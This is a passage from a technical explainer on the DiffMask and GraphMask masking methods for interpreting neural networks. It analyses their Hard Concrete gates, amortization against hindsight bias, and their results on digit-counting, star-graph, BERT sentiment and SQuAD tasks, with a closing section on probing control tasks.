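With the DiffMask settings, log(−l / r) is log 0.2, or −1.609, and multiplying by τ gives −0.322. The probability of keeping a token is therefore sigmoid(γ + 0.322), which is 0.995 for γ = 5, 0.58 for γ = 0, and 0.06 for γ = −3.

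The stretching step in the appendix of the DiffMask paper appears to contain a misprint. It reads s · (l − r) + r, whereas Louizos and colleagues have the equivalent of s · (r − l) + l, as does *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Both versions cover the range from l to r, but the printed one runs through it backward, so that a higher γ makes a token less likely to stay. At γ = 5 the keep probability would be 0.009. The appendix also sets the classifiers' initial bias to 5. With the correct formula, training starts from a nearly complete input and removes tokens gradually. With the printed one, it would start by deleting almost everything. (Readers who compare the two papers should know that Louizos and colleagues use γ for the lower limit of the stretch and log α for the number called γ here.)

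The probability of keeping a part depends on τ, l and r as well as γ. Captum's ready-made implementation, *BinaryConcreteStochasticGates*, defaults to a temperature of 2/3 and limits of −0.1 and 1.1, the values that Louizos and colleagues used in their experiments. With those settings, γ = 0 keeps a part with probability 0.83, compared with 0.58 in DiffMask. An upper limit above 1 also makes values of exactly one possible, whereas DiffMask's samples only come very close to one. This difference hardly matters when γ is high.

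### Multiplying votes over three layers

A mask at layer k keeps a token only if all the token's votes from layer 0 to layer k are non-zero. If the votes are drawn independently, the probability of keeping the token is the product of the individual keep probabilities. Suppose the classifiers at three layers return 5, 0 and −3 for the word "and" in the review.

| Layer | γ for "and" | Probability of a vote to keep | Probability that "and" stays in the mask |
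|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.064 | 0.037 |

At layer 0 there is no sign that "and" can be removed, at layer 1 the evidence is ambiguous, and by layer 2 the word is almost certainly removed. Even if the classifier at layer 3 returned 5, the probability of keeping the word would stay at 0.037.

The last column is also the attribution score that De Cao and colleagues report. They use the probability of a non-zero value rather than the average value because any value above zero lets information through. A score of 0.58 therefore means that the explainer gives no clear decision on whether to keep a word, not that the word has 58% of the influence of a word with a score of 1. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that GraphMask's scores ended up close to either 0 or 1.

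Adding up these probabilities over all the tokens gives the expected L0, which changes smoothly with γ and so has a useful gradient. GNNExplainer instead uses the sum of mask values as its size penalty, so a token with a value of 0.5 adds half as much to the penalty as a token with a value of 1. L0 counts both as one token kept, so partly fading a token out does not reduce it.

The divergence term still depends on samples. Whenever clipping sets a vote to zero, that sample gives no gradient for the vote's γ, because a small change in γ would leave the clipped value at zero. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their gradients sparse but expect no harm from it. The clipped function is smooth when averaged over the random draws, so a token dropped in one sample can still produce a gradient in another.

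### Masking hidden states

The same explainer design can also look for the hidden states that matter. For this variant, De Cao and colleagues use one mask per layer. The classifier for layer k reads the hidden states at that layer and marks which of them to replace:

ĥᵢ(k) = zᵢ(k) · hᵢ(k) + (1 − zᵢ(k)) · b(k).

Each layer has its own baseline vector b(k), since hidden states can differ greatly between layers. The model then recomputes everything from layer k + 1 upward. The objective is the same except that L0 now counts hidden states.

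This variant does not multiply votes across layers. If it did, a hidden state removed as useless at layer 2 would stay removed at layer 6, even if the model had moved important information into it by then. De Cao and colleagues want each layer's mask to show whether the hidden states there are "predictive of their own usefulness".

Masks on tokens show which words the model needs for its prediction, and masks on hidden states show where it stores the information it needs at each layer. Removing the token "warm" from the input removes all information about the word from the second run. Removing the hidden state above "warm" at layer 6 removes whatever the model has gathered at that position, but leaves any information about "warm" that other positions picked up at lower layers. So a word can be essential to the prediction even if its hidden state at layer 6 is not.

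### Amortization and look-ahead

Schlichtkrull and colleagues use "amortisation" to mean both training the explainer on many inputs and preventing it from looking ahead. An explainer can have either of these safeguards against hindsight bias without the other.

The reviews "slow but warm and funny" and "slow but funny" both contain the word "funny". A mask fitted to the first review can drop it, because "warm" would be enough to preserve the prediction, but dropping it from the second would reverse the label. A classifier at layer 0 receives the same vector for "funny" in both reviews and returns the same γ, so the only safe choice is to keep the word in both. At a higher layer, the hidden state at "funny" may encode that "warm" came earlier, which lets the classifier treat the two reviews differently.

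Amortization alone would not ensure this. An explainer could be trained on thousands of reviews but always read the model's top layer, where the hidden states may reveal both the verdict and which words support it. It could then learn to keep one positive word in every positive review and drop the others. This rule would work on new reviews, so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense, but it would still discard words that the model used to reach its verdict.

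The readout bottleneck of Schulz and colleagues is an explainer of roughly this kind. This trained network did worse than their per-sample method at matching object boxes and in the tile-deletion test. Its design comes from research on predicting where people look in a picture. A first run of the image classifier collects feature maps, the image counterpart of hidden states, from several depths. The explainer resizes them to match the layer that will receive the noise and uses three layers of 1×1 convolutions to combine them, treating each location of the image separately. A second run adds the noise. Schulz and colleagues trained the explainer for 20 passes over the ImageNet training set, so it has the benefit of amortization. But some of the feature maps come from layers above the one it masks, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that this makes it vulnerable to hindsight bias. GraphMask's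 explainer, by contrast, reads only what the model has available when it computes the message along an edge.

DiffMask's protection against hindsight bias is less clear-cut when it masks tokens, because the classifiers for layer k read hidden states above the input, up to layer k. At low layers, the classifiers have little information. At the top layer, the hidden states may contain most of what the model has computed, including the answer, so these classifiers too could learn a rule such as "keep one positive word". A token mask at layer k can show which words are dispensable given everything computed up to k, so the protection weakens as k rises. Masks on hidden states do not have this problem, because each classifier reads only the layer it masks.

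It is difficult to measure how much each safeguard contributes. To turn amortization off, both groups drop the explainer network, since training it on one example would be wasteful, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues note. They instead fit a separate γ for each part of a single input. But each γ follows the gradient of a loss that includes the model's final output for that input, so it also benefits from look-ahead. De Cao and colleagues had therefore in effect removed both safeguards when they found that their question-answering masks shrank back to senseless fragments without amortization. A cleaner experiment would train two explainers on the same inputs and give only one of them access to the top layer. Comparing DiffMask with the readout bottleneck can't replace this experiment, because the readout bottleneck also uses noise and never removes anything completely.

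One drawback of amortization is that the explainer must be retrained whenever the model changes. Schulz and colleagues replaced their classifiers' weights with random ones to see whether the heatmaps would change, but warned that the readout bottleneck's result meant little because they had not retrained it. An explainer can also make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs that a separate search on each input would avoid. And if it is large and trained on few inputs, it could memorize a mask for each, which would bring back the hindsight bias that amortization is supposed to prevent. Applying it to inputs that it did not see in training, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues do, guards against this.

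### A comparison with exact search

De Cao and colleagues tested whether the Hard Concrete distribution finds good masks. They trained a sentiment classifier with a single-layer GRU, a small recurrent network, on sentences from movie reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank). For sentences of up to 25 words, they could find the optimal mask by trying every one. They then fitted masks with the Hard Concrete distribution and with REINFORCE, subtracting a moving average of past losses to reduce the noise in REINFORCE's gradients. Neither method used amortization, so each sentence had its own mask parameters.

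| Measure (%) | DiffMask | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an optimal mask | 32.67 | 8.83 |
| F1 | 80.75 | 73.57 |
| Precision | 81.26 | 74.69 |
| Recall | 85.89 | 80.82 |
| Tokens kept | 30.58 | 33.13 |

Precision is the share of the method's kept tokens that exact search also keeps, recall is the share of exact search's kept tokens that the method also keeps, and F1 combines the two. DiffMask found an optimal mask almost four times as often as REINFORCE, and the two kept a similar number of tokens, so the advantage doesn't come from keeping more. Still, DiffMask missed the optimum in about two thirds of the sentences. The test used short sentences and a small model, and it doesn't show how the gap would grow with longer inputs, for which exact search is impossible.

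The figures measure how closely each method reproduces erasure's results, not how faithful its explanations are. A method with a perfect score would also reproduce erasure's hindsight bias. The comparison supports using the Hard Concrete distribution rather than REINFORCE to optimize masks.

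## Two counting tasks where the right explanation is known

To test whether explanations are faithful, De Cao et al. and Schlichtkrull et al. each trained a small network to compare two counts. The networks get almost every answer right, which they could not do without counting, so a faithful explanation must include everything they counted.

### More 8s than 1s

In the digit task, the model receives a sequence of up to ten digits and a query of two digits, such as 8 and 1, and has to predict whether the first query digit occurs more often in the sequence than the second. De Cao and colleagues generated 10,000 examples and set aside 10% of them for validation. Each position has a 50% chance of holding one of the two query digits, and otherwise holds one of the remaining eight. There are more than 10 billion possible sequences, so the model can't succeed by memorizing the training data. *When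 Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) later introduced a similar synthetic task, in which sequences are also classified by counting integers.

The model has two stages. In the first, a feed-forward network processes each position separately:

hᵢ = FFNN(n, m, xᵢ),

where n and m are the vectors for the two query digits and xᵢ is the vector for the digit at position i. Each hidden state hᵢ consists of only two numbers. In the second stage, a GRU reads the hidden states in order, and a linear layer turns its last state into the answer. The trained model gets more than 99% of the test examples right.

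The feed-forward network receives only one digit of the sequence at a time, so it cannot count, which is why De Cao and colleagues chose it over a second recurrent layer. When they plotted the hidden states, those of query digits were linearly separable from those of other digits. They infer that the first stage filters the digits and the GRU counts. At the hidden layer, the right explanation therefore gives equal credit to every 8 and every 1, and none to anything else.

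There is a strong case for including every 8 and every 1, because a model that skipped some of them would fail whenever the counts were close. Whether the other digits should get no credit is less certain. Separable states show that the GRU can distinguish a 3 from an 8, but it might still process the 3 in some way that doesn't affect the answer. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth. One could check this here by replacing the 3 with a 5 and measuring how far the GRU's last state moves.

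### One digit is enough

The sequence 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1 has three 8s and two 1s, so the answer is yes. Suppose a removed digit counts as neither an 8 nor a 1. If we keep a single 8 and remove everything else, the answer is still yes. If we remove that 8 too, the counts are tied at zero and the answer becomes no. The smallest sufficient subset is therefore any one of the three 8s. Of the 64 possible masks, 32 preserve the answer, including some that drop both 1s.

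Leave-one-out makes a different mistake. Removing any one of the 8s produces a tie and changes the answer, but removing one of the 1s does not. So leave-one-out gives credit to all the 8s and none to the 1s, although the model had to count the 1s to determine that three 8s were enough.

De Cao and colleagues found that exact search always reduced the sequence to a single digit. To compare methods, they scaled each method's credit for the hidden states to sum to 1 and measured its distance from the ground truth with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average. It is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ground truth would be infinite for erasure, which gives zero credit to states that should have some.

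| Method | Average divergence from the ground truth (nats) |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Schulz and colleagues | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. De Cao and colleagues used their own implementations of the two noise-based methods, one from Guan and colleagues and one from Schulz and colleagues.

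In the example sequence, each of the five 8s and 1s has a ground-truth share of 0.2. Giving all the credit to one 8 results in a divergence of 0.42. The divergence would be 0.32 with three matching digits and 0.22 with two, so an average of 0.27 is about what one would expect from short sequences in which half the digits match the query.

Scores in this range are a poor guide to what a method got wrong. An explanation that gave equal credit to every position, whether or not the digit was in the query, would have a divergence of 0.22 in a sequence where half the digits match. That is lower than the average for erasure, integrated gradients or Guan and colleagues' method. De Cao and colleagues do report, from an example, that both noise-based methods give too little credit to some of the query digits. DiffMask's score is easier to interpret, since an average of 0.00 is possible only if the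 method gives almost equal credit to all the right states in nearly every sequence.

### Equal credit at the embedding layer

When DiffMask masks the input digits instead of the hidden states, it assigns equal credit to every digit in the sequence at the embedding layer, so the 3 gets as much as an 8.

This is because the classifier at that layer reads only the digit's vector, and the query comes in one layer later. A 3 matters when the query is 3 and 5, for example, but not when it is 8 and 1. If all queries are equally likely, about half of the 3s in the data appear with a query that asks about them. Always dropping 3s would therefore often change the answer. The same is true of every other digit, so the only safe choice is to keep them all.

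One layer up, each hidden state combines the digit with the query. The classifier can now drop everything except the 8s and 1s, and the credit is spread evenly over them. The 3 gets credit at the embedding layer only because the vectors there don't contain enough information to rule it out, so this credit isn't evidence that the 3 affected the answer. De Cao and colleagues used the task mainly to show this difference between the layers, which a single list of important digits would hide.

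### Counting coloured edges

Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted the task to graphs. Each graph is a star, with one central node and 6 to 12 outer nodes, each joined to the centre by a coloured edge. A graph neural network receives a query of two colours, x and y, and has to predict whether there are more edges of colour x than of colour y.

The network has a single message-passing layer. All the nodes start with the same vector, which encodes the query. Each outer node sends a message to the center, computed with a separate set of weights for each colour. The center adds up the messages, and a small network turns the sum into the answer. The trained model classified every example correctly.

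The gold standard keeps every edge of the two query colours and discards the rest. There is even more reason than in the digit task to treat edges of the same colour equally, since they add exactly the same vector to the sum. Precision and recall below are measured against this gold standard.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
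| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask without amortization | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask with amortization | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search and GNNExplainer kept about one in six of the edges the network had to count. In the example Schlichtkrull and colleagues show, both methods and GraphMask without amortization keep just one edge of colour x. When the answer is no, even that edge is unnecessary, because an empty graph gives the same answer.

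*BAGEL* mentions a proposal to evaluate graph explanations by precision instead of accuracy, because accuracy can be misleadingly high when the explanation is small. In this task, precision would have ranked erasure search and GNNExplainer first, because neither ever kept an irrelevant edge. Only recall shows how many relevant edges they left out.

The most useful comparison is between the two versions of GraphMask, which use the Hard Concrete distribution and the same objective, but only one of which shares an explainer across graphs. Sharing raises recall from 26.2% to 100%. The version without sharing has low recall even though it uses exact zeros and an L0 penalty, so GNNExplainer's similarly low recall can't be due only to its soft mask values or its different penalties.

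Integrated gradients does far better than the per-graph masks, probably because it never looks for a small subset. It also had help, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose the threshold for keeping an edge that gave the best F1 on validation data, as they did for GNNExplainer and the information bottleneck. Nobody could do this on a real task with no gold standard. They also found that the scores varied greatly with the number of edges, so no single threshold worked for all graphs. Integrated gradients may have done so badly on the digits partly because the divergence used there also penalizes unequal credit among the digits that matter, whereas an edge only has to pass a threshold.

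Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that the information bottleneck left some credit on every edge. This is surprising, because their version, adapted from Schulz and colleagues' readout bottleneck, had both safeguards against hindsight bias. It used a shared explainer and had no look-ahead. Edges of the same colour gave the explainer identical inputs, so it had to give them identical scores, and its errors therefore applied to whole colours. A plausible reason for the leftover credit is that the method adds noise to messages without removing them completely, and penalizes the information that gets through instead of the number of edges kept. Evidently, a shared explainer without look-ahead can still produce a poor explanation when the objective is different.

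### What the edge explainer reads

For each edge, GraphMask's explainer takes as input the states of the two nodes and the message between them. The paper is inconsistent about which layer these states come from. The main equation uses the states from the layer below, which the network uses to compute the message. The appendix indexes them by the current layer, which under the paper's definitions would mean the states after the messages have been added up.

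This would make a large difference in the star graph, because after the addition the central node's state contains everything the network needs for its answer. An explainer that could read that state might learn to keep only the edges of colour x when the answer is yes, and to drop every edge when the answer is no. It would then preserve every answer with fewer edges than the gold standard, and recall would be far below 100%. The measured recall therefore suggests that the explainer read the earlier states, as the main equation specifies.

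A separate implementation, PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, is consistent with this reading because it collects the node states as they enter the layer, before any addition. Readers can check the original by running the code released by Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, which uses the star graphs as its default task and has an option to compare the masks with the gold standard.

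### Why a shared explainer keeps every 8 and every 1

In the digit task, a hidden state depends only on the query and on the digit at its own position. If positions i and j hold the same digit, then xᵢ = xⱼ and therefore hᵢ = hⱼ. The explainer g computes its number γ from the hidden state, so

γᵢ = g(hᵢ) = g(hⱼ) = γⱼ,

and both positions have the same probability of staying in the mask. The explainer has no way to pick out one of the three 8s. A mask fitted to a single sequence has a separate γ for every position, so it can keep one 8 and drop the others.

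A rule can treat equal digits alike and still be wrong. For the sequence 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1, the rule "keep only the 8s" gives the right answer and keeps three digits instead of five. Only other sequences can show that this rule is wrong. The table applies five rules to four sequences, again on the assumption that removed digits count as neither 8 nor 1.

| Rule | 8 1 8 3 8 1 (yes) | 1 8 1 5 (no) | 8 1 4 9 (no) | 7 8 2 0 (yes) | Digits kept |
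|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | no (wrong) | no | no | no (wrong) | 0 |
| Keep only 8s | yes | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) | yes | 6 |
| Keep only 1s | no (wrong) | no | no | no (wrong) | 5 |
| Keep 8s and 1s | yes | no | no | yes | 11 |
| Keep everything | yes | no | no | yes | 18 |

"Keep 8s and 1s" is the cheapest rule that never fails, and it matches the ground truth.

The assumption about removed digits needs some defence, because DiffMask learns its baseline vector. Suppose it learned a vector that the GRU processes as a 1. The explainer could then drop every 1 without changing anything, but it would have to keep all the other digits, or they would be processed as 1s too. More generally, the same vector replaces every removed digit, so a rule that never fails can drop only digits that play the same role in the count. In De Cao and colleagues' data, half the digits are outside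 the query and about a quarter match each of the two query digits. Dropping the digits outside the query leaves 50% of the sequence, while dropping one of the query digits leaves 75%. The L0 penalty therefore favours the right explanation, but this depends partly on how common each kind of digit is.

PyTorch Geometric's version of GraphMask has only half of this protection. It uses one small network for all the edges in a layer but retrains it for each graph it explains. In a star graph, it would have to treat edges of the same colour alike. But it could still drop all the edges of colour y, because it would never be trained on a graph where dropping them changes the answer.

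### When a state already contains the count

Equal digits have equal hidden states only because De Cao and colleagues gave the model a feed-forward first stage. They did this so that they could define the ground truth, but it also prevents the explainer from telling one 8 from another. The star graphs have the same property, because every outer node starts with the same vector.

Many networks do not have this symmetry. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) found that recurrent models trained to reproduce a number of tokens keep a single count variable, which rises as tokens come in and falls as the model reproduces them. Identical tokens therefore have different states depending on how many came before. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a linear readout from one position of a transformer's first block recovered how many more times a symbol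 had occurred than its inverse in the whole preceding sequence. This difference is the same kind of quantity as the number of 8s minus the number of 1s. The rounded readout was right in every case tested, though this was an exploratory result from one trained model.

Larger language models also carry counts in their hidden states. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) gave six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters a row of identical items to count. In all six, the running count could be read from the state at the last token of the prompt at every depth tested. The rounded readout matched the true count 69–96% of the time in early layers but was less accurate by the last layer. Changing this readable count at the last token did not change the models' answers, but shifting it across the item positions at middle depth did in three of the models.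 The evidence that the models used the count in this form is therefore weaker than the evidence that it was present.

Neither De Cao and colleagues nor Schlichtkrull and colleagues consider whether their argument would hold in such a network, but the digit task makes this easy to work out. Suppose the explainer reads the GRU's state at each position, and this state contains the number of 8s minus the number of 1s so far. The explainer could then keep fewer digits by keeping only those that change the answer so far. Before the first digit, the difference is zero and the answer is no.

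| Digit | 8s minus 1s so far | Answer so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | yes | keep |
| 1 | 0 | no | keep |
| 8 | 1 | yes | keep |
| 3 | 1 | yes | drop |
| 8 | 2 | yes | drop |
| 1 | 1 | yes | drop |

The rule keeps 8, 1, 8, which still gives yes. It works for every sequence because the kept digits always alternate between 8 and 1, starting with an 8. They include one more 8 than 1 when the answer for the full sequence is yes, and an equal number of each when it is no. On the four sequences in the earlier table, the rule keeps 6 digits instead of 11.

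Sharing the explainer across inputs doesn't prevent this, because the rule works on every input. The rule also doesn't need the final answer or any later position. A classifier needs only the current digit and the current difference. It keeps an 8 if the difference has just become 1, and a 1 if the difference has just become 0. Even the single-position classifiers in the appendix of the DiffMask paper could get the digit and the difference from their input.

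But the explanation would be wrong, because the model counted the last 8 and the last 1 as well. It would also depend on the order of the digits. If the same six digits came in the order 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 3, the rule would keep only the last 8, which is one of the explanations that erasure could produce. Hindsight bias returns because each state contains the answer up to that point, so the explainer can discard whatever leaves that answer unchanged.

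Training might not find this rule, and a small classifier may be unable to extract the exact difference from the GRU's state. For the digit task, De Cao and colleagues report results only for the embedding layer and the feed-forward layer, where the problem cannot arise. Training the same explainer on the GRU's states would test the argument. If the explainer still kept every 8 and every 1, something other than the equality of their states would have to be preventing the problem.

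## BERT models for sentiment and question answering

The counting tasks use tiny networks built so that the right explanation is known. De Cao and colleagues also applied DiffMask to two BERT models, a 12-layer one that grades the sentiment of sentences from movie reviews and a 24-layer one that finds answers to questions in Wikipedia passages. Nobody knows the right explanation for these models, so the evidence is indirect: whether predictions survive the masking, whether repeated training gives the same masks, and whether the masks make sense.

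### Sentiment with half the tokens removed

The sentiment model learned from 8,544 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. De Cao and colleagues trained DiffMask on it and compared the model's F1 with and without masking on 1,101 validation sentences.

| What DiffMask removed | Share removed (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 37.9 |
| Input tokens | 46.3 | 38.3 |
| Hidden states | 67.6 | 38.9 |

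They correctly conclude that masking does not make the model worse. But F1 measures agreement with the correct labels, while the explainer is supposed to preserve the model's own output. Since F1 went up, at least some predictions must have changed, and the score can't show how many. The original model is often wrong, so a changed prediction has a fair chance of being an improvement. Reporting how often the masked and unmasked runs gave the same label would have been more informative.

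Training also allowed a large divergence of 0.5, ten times the tolerance in the invented review example. With two possible labels, the model's probability for "positive" could fall from 0.90 to 0.43, changing its answer, without the divergence exceeding 0.5.

To check stability, De Cao and colleagues trained the explainer five times from different random starts. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.05 for input tokens and 0.03 for hidden states. This consistency makes it unlikely that DiffMask selects arbitrarily between equivalent words, as erasure must with "warm" and "funny". But it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer could make the same mistake in all five runs.

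The masks are also plausible. The dataset includes people's sentiment ratings for individual words, and DiffMask kept strongly positive or negative words through more layers than neutral ones. It kept adjectives and nouns but could remove determiners, pronouns and punctuation.

### Separator tokens

BERT adds special tokens to its input, with a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end of each text. In the sentiment model, DiffMask dropped both from the input even at the lowest layers. When it masked hidden states instead, the states at these positions were the most important.

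The classification token has the same input vector in every review, so that vector contains no information about any particular review. If the baseline vector replaces it, the position is still there, and the layers above can still bring in information from "warm" or "funny". But masking the hidden state at that position in layer 12 removes all the information available to the sentiment classifier on top of BERT, because the classifier takes only that state as input.

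A heatmap of hidden states is easy to misread because it usually labels each position with an input word. A high score means that the model stores something useful in the hidden state at that position, which may have nothing to do with the word.

In these experiments, the correct attribution is known only for the top layer. There, only the classification token's state can affect the output, so it should get the highest score. DiffMask gave it the highest score in 99% of validation sentences, and Schulz and colleagues' method did so in 71%. This tests faithfulness, but it is an easy test because it concerns one state in one layer.

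The separator is harder to explain because the classifier never reads its state directly. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model uses it to aggregate information from the sentence. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) had doubted the same idea for a 12-layer BERT in *What Does BERT Look At?*. Over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, but separators directed more than 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other. If they were aggregating information from the sentence, they should have attended to its words. Gradients also indicated that, from layer 5 upward, attending more or less to a separator would hardly change the output. Clark and colleagues therefore propose that attending to a separator is a "no-op", used when the head's function does not apply.

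These findings may not apply to the sentiment model. Clark and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning on a specific task, and *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that attention to the special tokens after fine-tuning depends on the task. A small gradient also shows only that small changes have little effect, and removing the state is a much larger change.

DiffMask's result gives some support to the aggregation idea. If the separator's state were the same in every review, training could make the layer's baseline vector a copy of it, and the explainer could then drop the separator without affecting the prediction. The explainer kept the separator, which suggests that its state differs between reviews in a way that matters. But training may have missed this solution, or filling a sentence with copies of the separator's state may disturb the model. One could test this by replacing the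 separator's state with the one from a different review. If the prediction stays the same, the state had no information specific to the review.

### The ablation of amortization and the baseline vector

De Cao and colleagues then turned off amortization for the hidden-state masks and fitted everything to a single sentence. DiffMask masked every hidden state at every layer, which is absurd as an explanation because it would mean the model needs none of its own computation. They attribute this result to the baseline vector, which had also been fitted to that sentence.

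It is easy to see how this can happen. If the mask removes every state at layer k, the rest of the model receives only copies of the baseline vector b. Let F stand for all the layers above k. The new output is

ŷ = F(b, b, …, b),

which does not depend on the sentence at all. But gradient descent can adjust b until ŷ matches the original output y. The mask then keeps nothing, the constraint holds, and no other solution has a lower L0. In layer 12 the solution can be written down directly: set b equal to the original state of the classification token. The classifier then receives exactly what it received before, and ŷ = y. The mask has removed every state, and the baseline vector has put the only important one back.

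In lower layers b can affect the output only through the layers above it, but it has 768 adjustable numbers and only a handful of label probabilities to match. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) showed that one trained input vector could make a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens. The method also worked for nearly 800 tokens of random words, which the model could not have guessed from its knowledge of language. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) argues that such vectors may work by brittle steering, for example by capturing the model's attention, and may not hold information that the model can use flexibly. This makes no difference for a mask, because any vector that triggers the right output is enough.

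This no longer works when many reviews share one baseline vector, because the model gives the same output for every review if the mask removes everything. Suppose that half the reviews originally got 0.90 for "positive" and half got 0.10. The best single output is 0.50, which has a divergence of 0.37 from each of them. With a tolerance of 0.05, the explainer would have to keep some states to tell the two groups apart. With the tolerance of 0.5 that De Cao and colleagues used, it could still remove everything. Their explainer kept about a third of the states, so the real model's predictions must have differed more than in this example.

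Amortization therefore prevents the mask from being tailored to one input and the baseline vector from encoding the answer. The ablation removed both protections at once, and the total masking comes from the baseline vector, so the result is not a clean demonstration of hindsight bias. In another run, De Cao and colleagues turned off amortization and also stopped learning the baseline vector. They judged from the heatmap that the method then had difficulty finding any meaningful pattern. A more useful comparison would fit a mask to each review but use the baseline vector learned from the whole dataset.

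For question answering, a baseline vector fitted to one input could not reproduce a confident prediction if it replaced every hidden state in a layer. The model's last step scores each position as the start or end of the answer. BERT adds position information only at the input, so if every state in a layer is the same vector, all later states are identical too, and every position gets the same score. With 384 positions, the longest input De Cao and colleagues allowed, the divergence from a confident prediction would be ln 384, or about 5.95. If the baseline vector also replaces the position information in the input, at least one token has to stay for the same reason, which may be why the unamortized masks on questions shrank to a fragment rather than to nothing.

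### Questions about a passage

The 24-layer model had already been trained on SQuAD. De Cao and colleagues trained DiffMask on 86,706 SQuAD questions with an even looser tolerance of 1. If the model was certain where the answer started, this tolerance allowed its probability for that position to fall from 1 to 0.37.

They compare several methods on a question that Feng and colleagues had also used, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage names two practice sites, San Jose State for the Panthers and Stanford University for the Broncos, and two hotels, the San Jose Marriott for the Panthers and the Santa Clara Marriott for the Broncos.

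| Method | What it marks as important |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | Little besides the answer, "Stanford University" |
| DiffMask without amortization | Much the same as exact erasure |
| Schulz and colleagues | Mostly the answer and words that show the type of question |
| Guan and colleagues | Mostly the answer and words that show the type of question |
| Integrated gradients | Many words, with no clear pattern |
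| DiffMask | The question, "practice" in both sentences, and all the places |

(In the paper, the caption below this comparison mixes up some of the methods. The labels on the individual panels agree with the main text.)

Exact erasure drops the whole question. Given only "Stanford University", the model returns "Stanford University" because it has nothing else to return. De Cao and colleagues say this cannot be a faithful explanation, and they are surely right that a model that answers different questions about the same passages must use the questions.

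This doesn't show that DiffMask's explanation is faithful. The explanation is plausible because a person might also read the question, find the sentences about practising and compare the places, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible explanations applies. De Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth here, and they make the comparison on a few examples. The paper doesn't indicate that these were chosen at random, and readers have to judge for themselves whether one heatmap is better than another.

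The figures for the whole validation set cover only DiffMask. On average, it drops conjunctions at the embedding layer and prepositions by the first layer, but keeps proper nouns until after layer 14 and punctuation until after layer 17. It also keeps question tokens longer than passage tokens. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can do without prepositions because it was originally trained largely to fill in missing words, and that nouns last longer because they make up 84% of the answers.

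Separators matter as inputs to the question answering model, unlike in the sentiment model, because a separator also marks where the question ends and the passage begins. That position varies between inputs, and the model may not be able to recover it from the other tokens.

In the higher layers, DiffMask masks more than 95% of the tokens, and the model still gives its original answer more than 90% of the time. This is a strong result for such short inputs. However, up to a tenth of these masks change the answer and therefore don't explain it. Anyone who uses the method should check for this on each input.

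When the model's answer was wrong, DiffMask still kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model was still considering the correct answer. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rate for wrong answers that don't overlap with the correct one, and how often DiffMask keeps other names of the same kind. Many wrong answers in SQuAD do overlap with the correct one, for example when the model includes one word too many, and in those cases keeping the model's answer also keeps the correct one.

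### What a layer "knows"

"Santa Clara Marriott" stays in the mask for the first 13 to 16 layers. De Cao and colleagues describe this as the time the model needs to "realize" that the hotel is irrelevant. The digit task suggests a more cautious reading, because there DiffMask kept the 3 at the embedding layer only because the query might have asked about 3s. The hotel would be the answer if the question were where the Broncos stayed. Its place in the mask at the lower layers shows only that the explainer could not rule it out from the states there, not that the model was weighing it as a possible answer.

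The drop after layer 13 is more interesting because it requires positive evidence in the hidden states. But the model may not use that evidence, since the explainer is a trained network and may combine pieces of information that the model never combines. Probing classifiers, which DiffMask resembles, had already faced the same objection.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure the problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. ELMo can't have represented tags made up later, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech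 minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe's 97.3% is thus poor evidence about ELMo, because the probe does nearly as well on tags that mean nothing.

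Researchers disagree about how to control for this. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that a random tag never depends on context, so the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer and the task looks nothing like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels, and reports that this removes the need to tune the probe's size. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

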